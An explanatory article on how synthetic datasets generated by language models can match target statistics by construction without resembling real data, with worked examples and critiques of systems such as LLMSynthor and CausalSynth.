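# Statistical artifacts in datasets generated by language models, and how to detect them

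## How a synthetic dataset can match real numbers without resembling real data

A synthetic dataset is a collection of records generated by a computer program instead of collected from the real world, such as patient records, survey answers, exam questions or conversations. Statisticians have made such data for decades, but large language models can now write the records from a plain description. These models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Researchers use the generated data to train and test other models, and in place of real people's data when they cannot get it.

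An artifact is a regular feature of a synthetic dataset that comes from how the dataset was made rather than from what it represents. Many artifacts are easy to spot, such as one surname appearing in every tenth record. An artifact is harder to spot when the synthetic data have the same average, frequency or success rate as real data because the process that generated them forced that number to match.

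### From a prompt to a dataset

Generating a synthetic dataset starts with a prompt, the written instruction that a user gives the model. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, distinguish zero-shot prompts, which contain only a description of the task, from few-shot prompts, which add perhaps three to five examples for the model to imitate. The model returns a batch of records. A person or a script then measures the batch (how many women, what average age), discards records that break the rules, changes the prompt and runs it again. Some frameworks formalise this cycle as "generate-evaluate-filter-refine", according to Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*. From here on, "generation loop" means this cycle, including the choices that people make between rounds. A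 researcher who rewrites the prompt after disliking the results is doing the same job as an automatic correction step.

Much of the appeal of synthetic data is its low cost. Nadăs and colleagues reproduce a comparison for 3,000 film-review sentences with sentiment labels: human annotators needed about 1,000 minutes and $221 to $300, while GPT-3 produced as many examples in about 46 minutes for $14.37. But a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 examples reached 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on 3,000 human-labelled sentences. Privacy is another reason to use synthetic data, since a hospital may be allowed to publish averages but not patient files.

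Before using a synthetic dataset, people usually compare a few of its summary statistics with real ones. A summary statistic is one number or table computed from a whole dataset, such as a mean, a frequency or a success rate. Summary statistics are easy to compute and anyone can read them. They are also often the only real data available for comparison, as Tang, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out about census-style totals in *LLMSynthor*. By contrast, measuring the distance between two complete distributions is hard when each record has many interrelated variables. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, say this is partly why existing checks rely on simpler substitutes, such as the distribution of each variable by itself and plots of correlations.

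### What a match can and cannot be evidence of

The marginal distribution of a variable is its distribution on its own, for example the share of patients who are over 65. A joint distribution covers several variables together, for example the share of patients who are over 65 and also ill, so it includes how the variables depend on one another. Adding up the cells of a joint distribution gives the marginals, but the marginals alone do not determine the joint distribution, because many joint distributions share the same marginals.

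Fidelity is how closely the full distribution of synthetic records, including the relations between variables, resembles that of real records. Judging fidelity requires knowing which numbers the generation loop had access to. A target statistic is a summary statistic that the loop received, optimised or used for selection. A held-out statistic is one that no step of the loop received or used.

If a loop keeps generating records until their average age is 57, the average will be 57 whether or not the records are realistic. Agreement that the loop would produce either way is a match by construction. It is not evidence of fidelity, because such evidence has to be less likely to appear when the records are unrealistic.

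A match by construction is a different problem from model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on their own output lose skills from one generation to the next. Such a match can mislead people about a single dataset, even if no model ever trains on it.

### An example with four cells

Suppose half of the real population is old, half of the whole population is ill, and 80% of the old people are ill. Then 40% of the population is old and ill, 10% is old and well, 10% is young and ill, and 40% is young and well.

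A language model now writes a first batch in which 60% of the people are old, 70% are ill, and illness is equally common at every age. The loop's targets are half old and half ill, so it corrects the batch in two steps. It first removes some old people and adds young people like those already there, until each age group is half of the total. That leaves 35% old and ill, 15% old and well, 35% young and ill, and 15% young and well. It then reduces the ill from 70% to 50% in the same way, which leaves each of the four combinations at 25%.

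| | Real data | First batch | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and ill | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Old and well | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Young and ill | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Young and well | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Share old | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Share ill | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Both marginals are now exact, and the total variation distance measures the error that remains. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Each corrected cell is off by 0.15, so the distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30. For the first batch, it was ½ × (0.02 + 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.28) = 0.28. The loop matched both of its targets exactly but moved the dataset slightly further from the real one.

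A held-out statistic exposes the problem at once. Among the old, 80% are ill in the real data and 50% in the synthetic data.

The distance can be much larger than 0.30. Any table that gives a share *a* to "old and ill", the same *a* to "young and well", and 0.5 − *a* to each of the other two cells matches both targets. Its distance from the real data is 2 × |*a* − 0.4|. At *a* = 0, every young person is ill and every old person is well. The distance is then 0.80, but the table still passes a check of the two marginals.

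The total variation distance also has a practical reading. Mix equal numbers of real and synthetic records, draw one at random, and ask somebody who knows both distributions to guess its origin. The best policy is to pick, for each cell, whichever source fills it more often: "real" for the old and ill and for the young and well, "synthetic" for the other two cells. That policy is right for 80% of the real records and 50% of the synthetic ones, so its accuracy is

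(0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65.

The general rule takes one more step. The best guesser's accuracy is half the sum, over all cells, of the larger of the two probabilities. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference. Over all cells the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to the total variation distance, TV for short, which gives

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

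With TV = 0.30 this is again 0.65. Tao and colleagues state the result in terms of the error rate, which is ½ − TV/2 for the best classifier. An actual classifier may be less accurate than the best one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound, TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, a 2020 paper on an older family of data generators, includes a proof of the inequality in that form. An accuracy of 65% therefore shows that TV is at least 0.30. At 50% the bound is zero, and a better classifier might still find a difference.

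A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones, then checks whether it beats chance on records it has not seen. In the four-cell case, a classifier that looked only at age, or only at illness, would stay at 50%, no better than chance. A score of 65% is the accuracy on single records, and the difference between the datasets is much clearer in large samples. In samples of 1,000 records, one would expect about 400 old and ill people in the real data and about 250 in the synthetic data, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

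### The same thing in hospital data

In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) twice asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for data on 6,166 surgical patients, with 13 variables each, and compared each result with VitalDB, an open database from a hospital in Seoul. The first prompt described the variables in words. In the resulting dataset, 50% of the patients had diabetes, compared with 10% in VitalDB, and only two of the 13 variables showed no statistically significant difference from the real data. The second prompt contained VitalDB's own means, standard deviations, ranges and proportions. This time 10.46% of the patients had diabetes, compared with 10.43% in VitalDB, and 12 of the 13 variables showed no statistically significant difference.

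The prompt had supplied the statistics for 11 of those 12 variables. The twelfth was the case number, a count from 1 to 6,166. So the comparison shows that GPT-4o could follow a numerical specification across thousands of rows, which was worth knowing, but a model that followed the specification without knowing any medicine would almost certainly have produced the same result.

The variable that failed to match was body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Barr and colleagues had given GPT-4o no statistics for it and had told the model to compute it from each patient's height and weight. Average height and average weight matched the real data, but the average index was 23.60 instead of 23.32. A rough calculation from the published means and confidence intervals suggests that GPT-4o drew height and weight almost independently of each other. If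 the two were unrelated among the synthetic patients, the index would average about 23.6, with a standard deviation of about 5. The synthetic standard deviation is about 5.2, while the real one is about 3.6 because taller people tend to weigh more, which keeps the index in a narrower range. This would be the same problem as in the four-cell table, but with more cells. Barr and colleagues did not test relations between variables directly, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

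Newer models reproduce such relations better, though unevenly. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 Japanese hip-fracture records with 12 variables and gave three models the same aggregate figures: the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum for nine numerical variables, and category shares for the other three. They included no correlations in the prompt but told the models to keep relations within each patient clinically plausible. Each model generated a dataset of 1,000 patients in a single attempt.

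| | Real data | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in nine means (supplied), in standard deviations | | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average gap in 36 correlations (not supplied) | | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Largest gap in one correlation | | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |
| Correlation of total therapy with length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |

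Gemini's means are almost perfect, and GPT's are the worst of the three by a wide margin, so ranking the datasets by agreement with the supplied figures would put GPT's last. Yet GPT's dataset has the smallest average gap on the correlations, which were held out. In Claude's dataset, the amount of therapy is almost unrelated to length of stay, although the two are strongly positively correlated in the real hospital data.

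Even within a single column, the mean and standard deviation can match the real data while the distribution differs. The Barthel Index scores a patient's independence in daily activities from 0 to 100. At admission, its mean was 15.9 and its standard deviation 26.6 in both the real data and Gemini's. But the real data had a median of 5 and a 75th percentile of 15, compared with 0 and about 26 in Gemini's.

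Momosaki and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the Barthel score at discharge. One fitted to real records explained 26% of the variation in other real records. Those fitted to the GPT and Gemini datasets explained 17% and 15% of the variation in the real sample, and the one fitted to the Claude dataset did worse than guessing the average. The Claude regression had explained 63% of the variation within its own synthetic data, so it would have looked successful if tested only on the synthetic records.

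One dataset per model is too little to rank the models. The study also had no comparison dataset with independently drawn columns, so it cannot show how much the models' medical knowledge contributed. That knowledge probably had some effect, since Gemini was not far off on the correlation between therapy and length of stay without having been given it. When a model's data matches a statistic it was not given, the match is evidence of fidelity that matching the supplied means cannot provide.

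### How a gap closes without fidelity

The four-cell loop repeatedly measured its distance from the target and corrected until it matched. Filtering can match a target without any correction step. For example, a script can make ill patients half of a file by deleting the surplus ill patients. Large-scale deletion is ordinary practice. In *Assessing Generative Models for Structured Data*, Cannon, Laird and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for rows of a credit-card fraud table. They found that 63% of the output was invalid and analysed the rest.

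A synthetic dataset can also match real numbers when its maker conditions the model on real attributes, copying age, sex and region from actual people and having the model fill in the rest. The copied columns match because they are real. Examples in a prompt can leak into the output in a similar way. On a breast-cancer table, Cannon and colleagues compared each numerical column with the real training data, using a measure on which 0 means identical distributions, and kept the score of the worst column. GPT-2 with examples in its prompt scored 0.06, while a held-out portion of the real data scored 0.11. The second score is a real-versus-real baseline, the difference between two separate samples of real data, and a synthetic set that scores lower should arouse suspicion. Cannon and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had returned near-copies of the examples with a few values changed.

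Errors can also cancel in an average. In the corrected four-cell data, illness is 30 percentage points too rare among the old and 30 points too common among the young, but the overall rate is exactly right.

Finally, people try several set-ups and keep the one whose result is closest to the real figure. If one attempt has a 10% chance of landing near that figure by luck, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts will. Cannon and colleagues disclose that the GPT-2 score of 0.06 was the lowest of 15 runs. Many projects keep no record of discarded attempts, so readers can't tell how many were made.

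### When matching is the whole point

Making data match a known total is legitimate, and pollsters do it with nearly every survey. They give each respondent a weight, then repeatedly adjust the weights for age, sex and region in turn until the weighted sample has the same shares of each group as the census. This can improve the estimates considerably if the people who answered resemble those in their group who did not. But pollsters would not offer the match with the census as proof that the voting figures are right, because the weights were chosen to produce it.

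*Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, a 2025 paper on text generation, treats matching real data in key attributes as part of what makes synthetic data good, and builds its method around that aim. For some purposes, matching the basics is enough. Momosaki and colleagues suggest using aggregate-based datasets to write and debug analysis code, or to settle what a variable means, before a team gets access to real patient files. A user with that purpose should want the totals to match. But when a dataset is built to match certain totals, the match is not evidence that it resembles real data in other ways.

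Matching enough targets would guarantee fidelity, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of variables. A third target, the share of the old who are ill, fixes the whole four-cell table. Twelve yes-or-no variables have 4,096 possible combinations and so 4,095 free numbers. Whatever the generator, all 12 marginals and all 66 pairwise relations together fix only 78 of them. Real data have more structure than an arbitrary table, so far fewer than 4,095 targets might be enough, but pairwise relations often aren't. Zhang and colleagues report that checks on single columns and correlations frequently miss records that break a fixed rule of the table. Cannon and colleagues found that GPT-2, after further training on each real table, reproduced the pairwise pattern fairly well in some tables but still lost most of the strong three-way dependencies in two tables out of three. GPT-2 is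 far behind current models, so its failure rate doesn't indicate theirs.

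## A loop that is told which statistics to match

Many generation loops leave no record of the statistics used to guide them. LLMSynthor, a system from McGill University, is easier to judge because its published procedure includes the target statistics. *Large Language Models for Data Synthesis* (Tang, Kong and Sun, 2025) describes the system and tests it on online purchases, American households and trips across Tokyo. Readers who know the procedure can tell which statistics in the results were given to the loop.

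### One round of the loop

The user supplies real records, or at least totals computed from them. Each round then has six steps:

1. A script computes a frequency table for every variable in the synthetic records made so far. It divides a numerical variable such as age into six bins, each holding about a sixth of the real records.
2. The language model reads a summary of the variables and names up to three groups of variables that it expects to be related. The script computes a joint frequency table for each group.
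3. The script computes the same tables from the real data and finds the differences. Where the synthetic records fall furthest short, it splits the bin into eight narrower ones.
4. The model receives the differences and proposes up to five types of record, each with a count. A type has one value for each categorical variable and a range for each numerical one, for example "40 purchases by women aged 25 to 31, who buy clothes for $20 to $60 and pay online".
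5. Ordinary code draws the requested number of records from each type, picking numerical values at random within the ranges.
6. The code adds the new records to the old ones, and the next round starts.

Tang and colleagues ran 100 rounds, mostly with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. They prompted the model to follow the differences without improvising and to justify each record type by going through the frequencies one by one.

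Tang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, if a target starts with a large gap, the expected gap falls below any chosen tolerance after a finite number of rounds. One assumption is that each new batch is closer to the real data, on average, than the records collected so far. Another is that a dataset with no gap on its targets follows the true distribution. They defend the second assumption on the grounds that they chose the statistics to cover the structure they wanted to preserve. But it is false in general, since the corrected four-cell table matched both marginals exactly and still did not follow the true distribution. Without that assumption, the theorem shows only that the loop will reach its targets.

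### Closing a gap in bike trips

Suppose a file of 1,000 synthetic trips contains 100 bike trips, and the target is 30%. Adding 200 bike trips isn't enough, because each of them also raises the total. The required number *x* satisfies

(100 + *x*) / (1,000 + *x*) = 0.30,

which gives *x* = 200 / 0.7, or about 286. If the loop adds trips in batches of 100, a first batch of bike trips raises the share from 10% to 18%, a second raises it to 25%, and another 86 trips close the gap.

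The calculation works no matter who the riders are. Suppose people under 40 made 400 of the first 1,000 trips, including 80 of the 100 bike trips, and their target share of all trips is 40%. The loop adds 1,000 trips: 500 by older people on bikes, 100 by older people using other transport, and 400 by younger people using other transport. Of the 2,000 trips now in the file, 600 are by bike and 800 are by people under 40, which matches both targets exactly. But younger people's share of the bike trips has fallen from 80% to 13%.

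LLMSynthor would correct this error if the model named age and transport as a related group. Otherwise, the loop would not detect it.

The target can also be partly artificial. In the Tokyo experiment, the transport labels in the real GPS data were unreliable, so Tang and colleagues gave each real trip a new label at random, with walking more likely for short trips and driving for long ones. The target shares of walking, cycling and driving therefore came from this rule, and synthetic data that matches them reproduces the rule's output.

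### The classical way to match totals

Statisticians have used iterative proportional fitting to close such gaps in census tables since 1940. The method starts with a table from a real sample and multiplies each row by the factor that corrects its total. It then does the same for the columns, which usually makes the row totals wrong again, so it repeats both steps until all the totals match. Pollsters' weighting works the same way, as did the correction of the four-cell table.

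Multiplying whole rows and columns leaves one thing unchanged, the odds ratio. In the first 1,000 trips, younger people's odds of cycling were 80 to 320, and older people's were 20 to 580. The first odds are 7.25 times the second. If those trips had come from a real travel survey, this ratio would be real information about who cycles, and iterative proportional fitting would preserve it:

| Share of all trips | First 1,000 trips | After the loop adds 1,000 | After proportional fitting |
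|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, bike | 8% | 4% | 21.6% |
| Under 40, other | 32% | 36% | 18.4% |
| 40 and over, bike | 2% | 26% | 8.4% |
| 40 and over, other | 58% | 34% | 51.6% |
| All bike trips | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| All trips by under-40s | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Odds ratio | 7.25 | 0.15 | 7.25 |

Both methods reach the targets, so we cannot use the targets to judge which table is better. If the sample is out of date or comes from the wrong city, the classical method preserves the wrong ratio. It also cannot create a combination that is missing from the sample, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. A language model can propose the missing combination and can work without a sample, but the user then has to rely on the model for which combinations are plausible.

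That trade may be worthwhile in countries without usable census records. *A large language model framework for sample-free population synthesis* (Jones, Dawson and Mills, 2026) describes a similar loop that generates whole households from published totals and corrects them according to the remaining gaps. In tests for 109 countries, it scored 0.003 for gender, 0.026 for household size, 0.062 for household composition and 0.128 for age, on an error measure where 0 is a perfect match. The loop works by reducing its gaps from the target distributions, so these scores mostly measure how well it did that. They are much weaker evidence about whether the right people live together, which is the harder question for anyone using the households to simulate an epidemic.

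### A shop with known rules

For their first experiment, Tang and colleagues invented an online shop and wrote the rules that connect the six variables of each purchase. Age, gender and location (a developed or a developing area) are independent of one another. Age and gender determine how likely a customer is to buy from each of four product categories. Young men, for instance, choose electronics half of the time, and young women a fifth of the time. The category determines the distribution of prices, and the location determines how likely the customer is to pay online.

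Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 purchases from these rules as reference data. They trained five rival methods on the full records, including TabSyn, a neural network designed for tables, and then compared every method's output with the same 2,000 purchases. LLMSynthor came closest on all six marginals. The largest difference was in price, which ranged from 0 to 2,000. LLMSynthor's prices would have to move by 12.8 on average to match the reference distribution, and the best rival's by 113.

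In a classifier two-sample test, LLMSynthor did best on most marginals, though not consistently, as the paper claims. TabSyn's ages and product categories were harder to distinguish from the reference data. Tang and colleagues report that LLMSynthor had the lowest errors on all groups of related variables. The rivals had more detailed data, since they learned from complete records while LLMSynthor's language model worked from summary tables.

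Still, all six marginals were targets, and most of the joint scores probably measured targets as well. The groups for those scores came from the links in the shop's rules, and the loop's targets included groups that the model predicted would be related. Two of the linked pairs, price by category and payment by location, appear in the paper's convergence curves.

In this shop, matching the right targets would be nearly enough. With age and price in six bins each, the six variables have 1,152 possible combinations, so their joint distribution has 1,151 free parameters. But the shop's rules are so simple that three joint tables, with 70 free parameters in total, determine the whole distribution: age by gender by category, price by category, and payment by location. LLMSynthor also requests three groups in each round.

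There is no such guarantee with real purchases. Older customers may avoid paying online, or may do so only for expensive goods, and nobody can get a complete list of such links from the data in advance. Even in the invented shop, the three tables are sufficient only for someone who knows that there are no other links. A loop could match all three and still produce older customers who pay mostly in cash. The rate of online payment by age would therefore make a good held-out statistic, because the rules fix it at 52% for every age.

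Tang and colleagues came close to demonstrating a match by construction themselves when they reran LLMSynthor with only the marginals as targets. The marginals stayed accurate, but the relations between variables, such as the one between age, gender and product, became noticeably worse. They rightly present this as a reason to include joint targets. It also suggests that the model's general knowledge of shopping had contributed rather little to those relations. However, the evidence is a set of plots without error figures. The shop was also imaginary, so the model could hardly have guessed its exact percentages, and its knowledge might help more with real data.

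In another run, Tang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-nano with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the distributions still matched well. They conclude that the system is robust. One would expect the same result if the loop did most of the matching and the model only had to follow instructions.

### Predicting customers' behaviour

Tang and colleagues also ran a more independent test of whether synthetic purchases are useful for training a predictor. They defined two new labels, a customer's sensitivity to discounts and long-term value, and computed them only after the data existed. They trained classifiers on each method's synthetic records and tested them on the reference data. The classifiers trained on LLMSynthor's records did best.

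Neither label was a target, so this is better evidence than the marginals. But Tang and colleagues computed both labels with fixed formulas, using the same ones for real and synthetic records. The discount score, for example, goes up when the price is low for its category, when the customer pays in cash, and when the customer lives in a developing area. Even an unrealistic purchase therefore gets the correct label for its price, payment method and location. A classifier could learn much of the formula from records with independently drawn columns, provided they covered the same range of customers. The test would be more demanding if the label were something that customers had done.

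The discount label is also simpler than it looks, because only two of its three levels can occur. A score above 1 counts as high, a score below −1 as low, and anything else as middling. The price term in the formula always lies between −1 and 1, and the other terms are never negative, so no customer can score below −1.

### Closer than two real samples

LLMSynthor's gender distribution had a total variation distance of 0.002 from the reference data. Two real samples of the same size would usually differ by more than that, so the close match is a sign that the loop was told to match this statistic.

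The following calculation is not in the paper, but its ingredients are. In the shop's rules, 45% of customers are men. If one draws two independent samples of 2,000 customers, the difference between their shares of men has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0157.

With only two categories, the total variation distance is simply the size of this difference. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average size is the standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.8. Two real samples would therefore differ by 0.013 on average. The other three categorical variables show the same pattern:

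| Variable | LLMSynthor | Best of the five rivals | Expected between two real samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Location | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| Payment method | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| Product category | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

The last column assumes that the synthetic file also has 2,000 records and that all records are independent. A larger synthetic file would not remove the discrepancy. Even a generator that reproduced the 45% exactly would differ from the reference sample by 0.009 on average, because the reference sample has sampling error too.

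About one pair of real samples in nine would differ by 0.002 or less on gender, so a single gap that small is not very surprising. Small gaps on all four variables at once are much harder to explain by chance. A simple explanation is that the loop's target was the share of men among these 2,000 customers, including any chance deviation from the true 45%. The rivals had trained on the same customers, which may be why the best of them also had smaller gaps than expected on three variables.

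None of this suggests misconduct, since LLMSynthor worked as its designers intended. But when the origin of a dataset is unclear, agreement closer than sampling noise is a useful warning sign, because it suggests that the person or script that produced the data had access to the sample used for the comparison. In the breast-cancer data that Cannon and colleagues examined, an unusually close match pointed to copied records, while here it points to a generator that was given statistics to match. A dataset without this sign may still have been tuned in the same way, since a loop could use last year's figures as its target and differ from this year's by a normal amount.

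Tang and colleagues had the rules that generated the shop's purchases, so they could easily have fixed this by drawing another 2,000 purchases and scoring every method against those. On the fresh sample, LLMSynthor's advantage on gender would have largely disappeared among the random differences, though its lead on price might well have remained.

### What happens inside a range

For numerical variables, the model instead proposes a range, and the code draws values from it, typically with every value equally likely. The loop can put the right number of customers between 20 and 25, but it cannot make 24 more common than 21 within that range.

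The published error for age fits this account. On the measure that gave 12.8 for price, LLMSynthor's age distribution was 1.13 years from the reference data. A rough calculation from the shop's rules suggests that two real samples would be about half a year apart. So the frequencies that the loop could correct directly were closer to the reference data than two real samples would be to each other by chance, and the ages were further away.

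A test that uses the loop's own bins would miss differences within them, which finer bins would reveal. If all six bins match exactly, the real and synthetic data have the same share of customers below each bin boundary. Between boundaries, those shares can still differ by up to one sixth, the share of records in each bin. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest such difference across all ages. With 2,000 records in each dataset, it would flag a difference above about 0.043 at the usual 5% level.

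An even simpler check is to count how many incomes are round numbers. People tend to round the income they report, so a real file has many values such as 40,000 or 65,000. If code draws whole dollars evenly from a wide range, only about one income in 1,000 will end in three zeros.

### Fifteen thousand households

Tang and colleagues moved to real data with 15,380 households of two to five people from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Each household has four variables, such as home ownership and number of vehicles, and each member has five, such as age and income. They compared the loop with three specialised methods for generating populations, but not with iterative proportional fitting.

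To measure usefulness, Tang and colleagues wrote 16 queries of the kind a planner might ask. None is the marginal of a single variable. Four depend only on how ages combine within a household, such as the share of households with both a child and someone aged 65 or over. The other 12 connect different variables, such as income with race or vehicles with income. The loop would have received some of these relations as targets whenever the model named the right group. Tang and colleagues do not list the groups it named, so readers cannot cleanly separate the queries that were targets from those that were held out.

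LLMSynthor had the lowest error of the four methods on ten queries. A selection shows how uneven the results were:

| Query | Real | LLMSynthor | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households with a child and someone aged 65 or over | 3% | 3% | 17% to 22% |
| Median income of households with a Black member | $58,400 | $54,335 | $79,100 to $103,128 |
| Average age of owners minus that of renters | 14.9 years | 20.7 years | −0.6 to 0.3 years |
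| Couples in which both adults work | 12% | 17% | 1% to 16% |
| Households headed by a single woman, under $15,000 per person | 7% | 10% | 4% to 6% |

The first row is probably the best evidence in the paper that the language model contributed something of its own. Two of the competing methods assign a household to a class and then draw its members separately, so grandparents and children end up together far too often. LLMSynthor's model proposes the household as a unit and can use what it has learned about families. The missing list matters because a target describing the ages within households could also have produced that 3%, though a person-by-person age distribution could not.

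The paper's summary is more favourable than its results. According to the text, LLMSynthor has the lowest average error in all six categories of queries, but on vehicle queries its average relative error was 0.35, compared with 0.24 for a rival method, NVI. Averaging relative errors also exaggerates some of LLMSynthor's advantages. When the true share is 2% and a method gives 18%, the relative error for that query is 8, which is enough to dominate the category's average.

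None of the 16 queries checks whether each household is possible. Frequency tables can also miss impossible families, since a father younger than his son still counts as one man of his age, and their household still counts as one of its size. Deleting such families would remove the visible errors but would also shift the totals that the loop had just matched.

A check for impossible households misses relationships that are possible but wrong. Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that common evaluations often give little insight into whether synthetic tables preserve the relationships in real data, and propose extracting simple rules from both tables and comparing them. Applied to these households, the method could show whether owning a home is associated with the same ages and incomes in both files. It would be most informative for combinations that the loop had never compared. An auditor would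 need the list of groups the model named in each round to find those combinations.

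## Filtering and revising until the output passes

Deleting impossible families from a synthetic census shifts its totals, because the deleted families are not a random sample of all families. The same can happen whenever a script or a person rejects some kinds of record more often than others, even without a target like LLMSynthor's.

### What a filter does to the mix

Suppose a generator produces records of type *v* with probability P(*v*), and a filter accepts such a record with probability φ(*v*). A type can be as broad as "old and ill" or as narrow as one combination of 37 medical readings. The chance that the generator produces a record of type *v* and the filter keeps it is the product P(*v*)φ(*v*). Added up over all types, these products give the share of records that pass, Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 again, so the accepted data follow

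P(*v*)φ(*v*) / Z.

This equals P(*v*) only if φ(*v*) = Z for every type that occurs, meaning the filter accepts all types at the same rate. The filter's overall strictness doesn't matter. Rejecting 90% of records at random wastes money but preserves the distribution, whereas a filter that rejects only 1% can remove every record of a rare disease. The formula applies to any rule for keeping records, including one that keeps attack prompts because they succeeded.

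### Unusual patients fail more often

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth* (a misprint for CausalSynth, the name of their system), prove this formula and measure φ for several language models. In CausalSynth, ordinary code draws the facts of each record from a causal model, a set of rules for which variables influence which others. A language model turns the facts into text, such as a clinical note. A verifier then extracts the facts from the text and compares them with the originals, and the system rejects the text if any differ.

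Language models fail this check more often when the facts are unusual. If the facts describe someone with a high income who spends little, the model may describe a high spender instead, because high income and high spending appear together more often in the text it learned from.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on ALARM, a standard causal model of intensive-care monitoring with 37 variables. They called combinations of facts typical if the causal model gave them a high probability and atypical if it gave them a low one. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, passed on the first attempt for 82% of the typical cases but only 18% of the atypical ones. Its overall rate was 66%, from which one can work out the share *t* of typical cases:

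0.82*t* + 0.18(1 − *t*) = 0.66, so *t* = 0.75.

Atypical cases therefore made up 25% of the records before filtering and about 7% (0.25 × 0.18 / 0.66) of the accepted records.

CausalSynth does not stop at the first failure. It keeps the facts, tells the model which ones it got wrong and asks for a new text, up to ten attempts in all. This repairs most of the damage:

| | Before filtering | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
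|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cases accepted | | 82% | 99% |
| Atypical cases accepted | | 18% | 88% |
| Atypical share of the data | 25% | 6.8% | 22.9% |
| Total variation distance from the unfiltered data | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The distances in the table, calculated from the change in the atypical share, agree with those that Cheng and colleagues report. Elsewhere they give the mix on ALARM as 94% typical and 6% atypical, which does not fit the distance they report. With that mix, 78% of first attempts would have passed instead of 66%, and the distance would have been about 0.05.

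For a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, the reported distance after one attempt was 0.38. Differences between the two groups cannot explain all of this distance, because even losing every atypical record would produce a distance of only 0.25. The filter must also have changed the mix within the groups, presumably because some typical cases are harder to write than others.

Cheng and colleagues offer a proof that feedback cannot increase the distortion if each new attempt is at least as likely to succeed as the last and acceptance grows by at least as large a factor for hard types as for easy ones. These conditions are not quite enough. For example, suppose two equally common types, A and B, have first-attempt pass rates of 50% and 51%, and feedback makes A certain to pass on the second attempt but does not help B. Within two attempts, 100% of A and 76% of B will pass, and A's share of the accepted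 data rises from 49.5% to 56.8%. Both conditions hold, but the distortion has grown. This problem did not arise in the ALARM results because the atypical cases stayed harder than the typical ones.

The filter is still useful because it makes the texts more accurate. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the verifier, every text passed, and the mix of facts was exactly as the code had drawn it. But only 45% of the individual facts in the texts were right, compared with 99% in the full system.

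### Keeping a log of the failures

CausalSynth logs the facts of every case that fails all ten attempts. With Llama-3.1-70B on ALARM, the log would contain 12% of the atypical cases. A user can check the log to see which kinds of patient are missing, which is impossible to tell from the accepted records alone.

If a log shows how often each type passed, a user can also undo much of the distortion by weighting each accepted record by 1/φ(*v*). Cheng and colleagues suggest this among other uses of their log. After a single attempt, a typical record would get a weight of 1/0.82, or 1.22, and an atypical one 1/0.18, or 5.56. These weights bring the share of atypical cases back to 25%.

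Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted records have a large influence on it. By a standard formula for survey weights, 1,000 accepted records would give an average about as precise as one from 660 unweighted records. Weighting also cannot restore a type of record that never passed. And it assumes that the accepted atypical cases resemble the rejected ones, although the rejected ones were probably the strangest.

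For each type, an auditor would ideally have counts of the records generated, the attempts made and the records accepted. A list of final failures gives only the difference between the number generated and the number accepted.

### A length filter that corrects the mean

A filter can also produce a match by construction. Suppose real reviews are mostly very short, with a few very long ones, and average 120 words. A language model writes reviews of more even length, which average 136 words. Someone notices the difference and discards every synthetic review above 150 words:

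| Length of review | Real | Synthetic | Synthetic, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 words | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 140 words | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 200 words | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 380 words | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 120 | 136 | 120 |
| Standard deviation | 132 | 37 | 20 |

The filter makes the mean exactly right, but it leaves the total variation distance at 0.80 and cuts the spread, which was already far too small, by almost half.

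A comparison that looks more thorough can hide a similar problem. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) compares the lengths of synthetic course reviews with those of public reviews of OMSCS, an online master's programme in computer science. The median was 122 words for the synthetic reviews and 104 for the real ones, and 92% of the synthetic reviews fell between 43 and 311 words, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real ones. The paper concludes that the lengths match.

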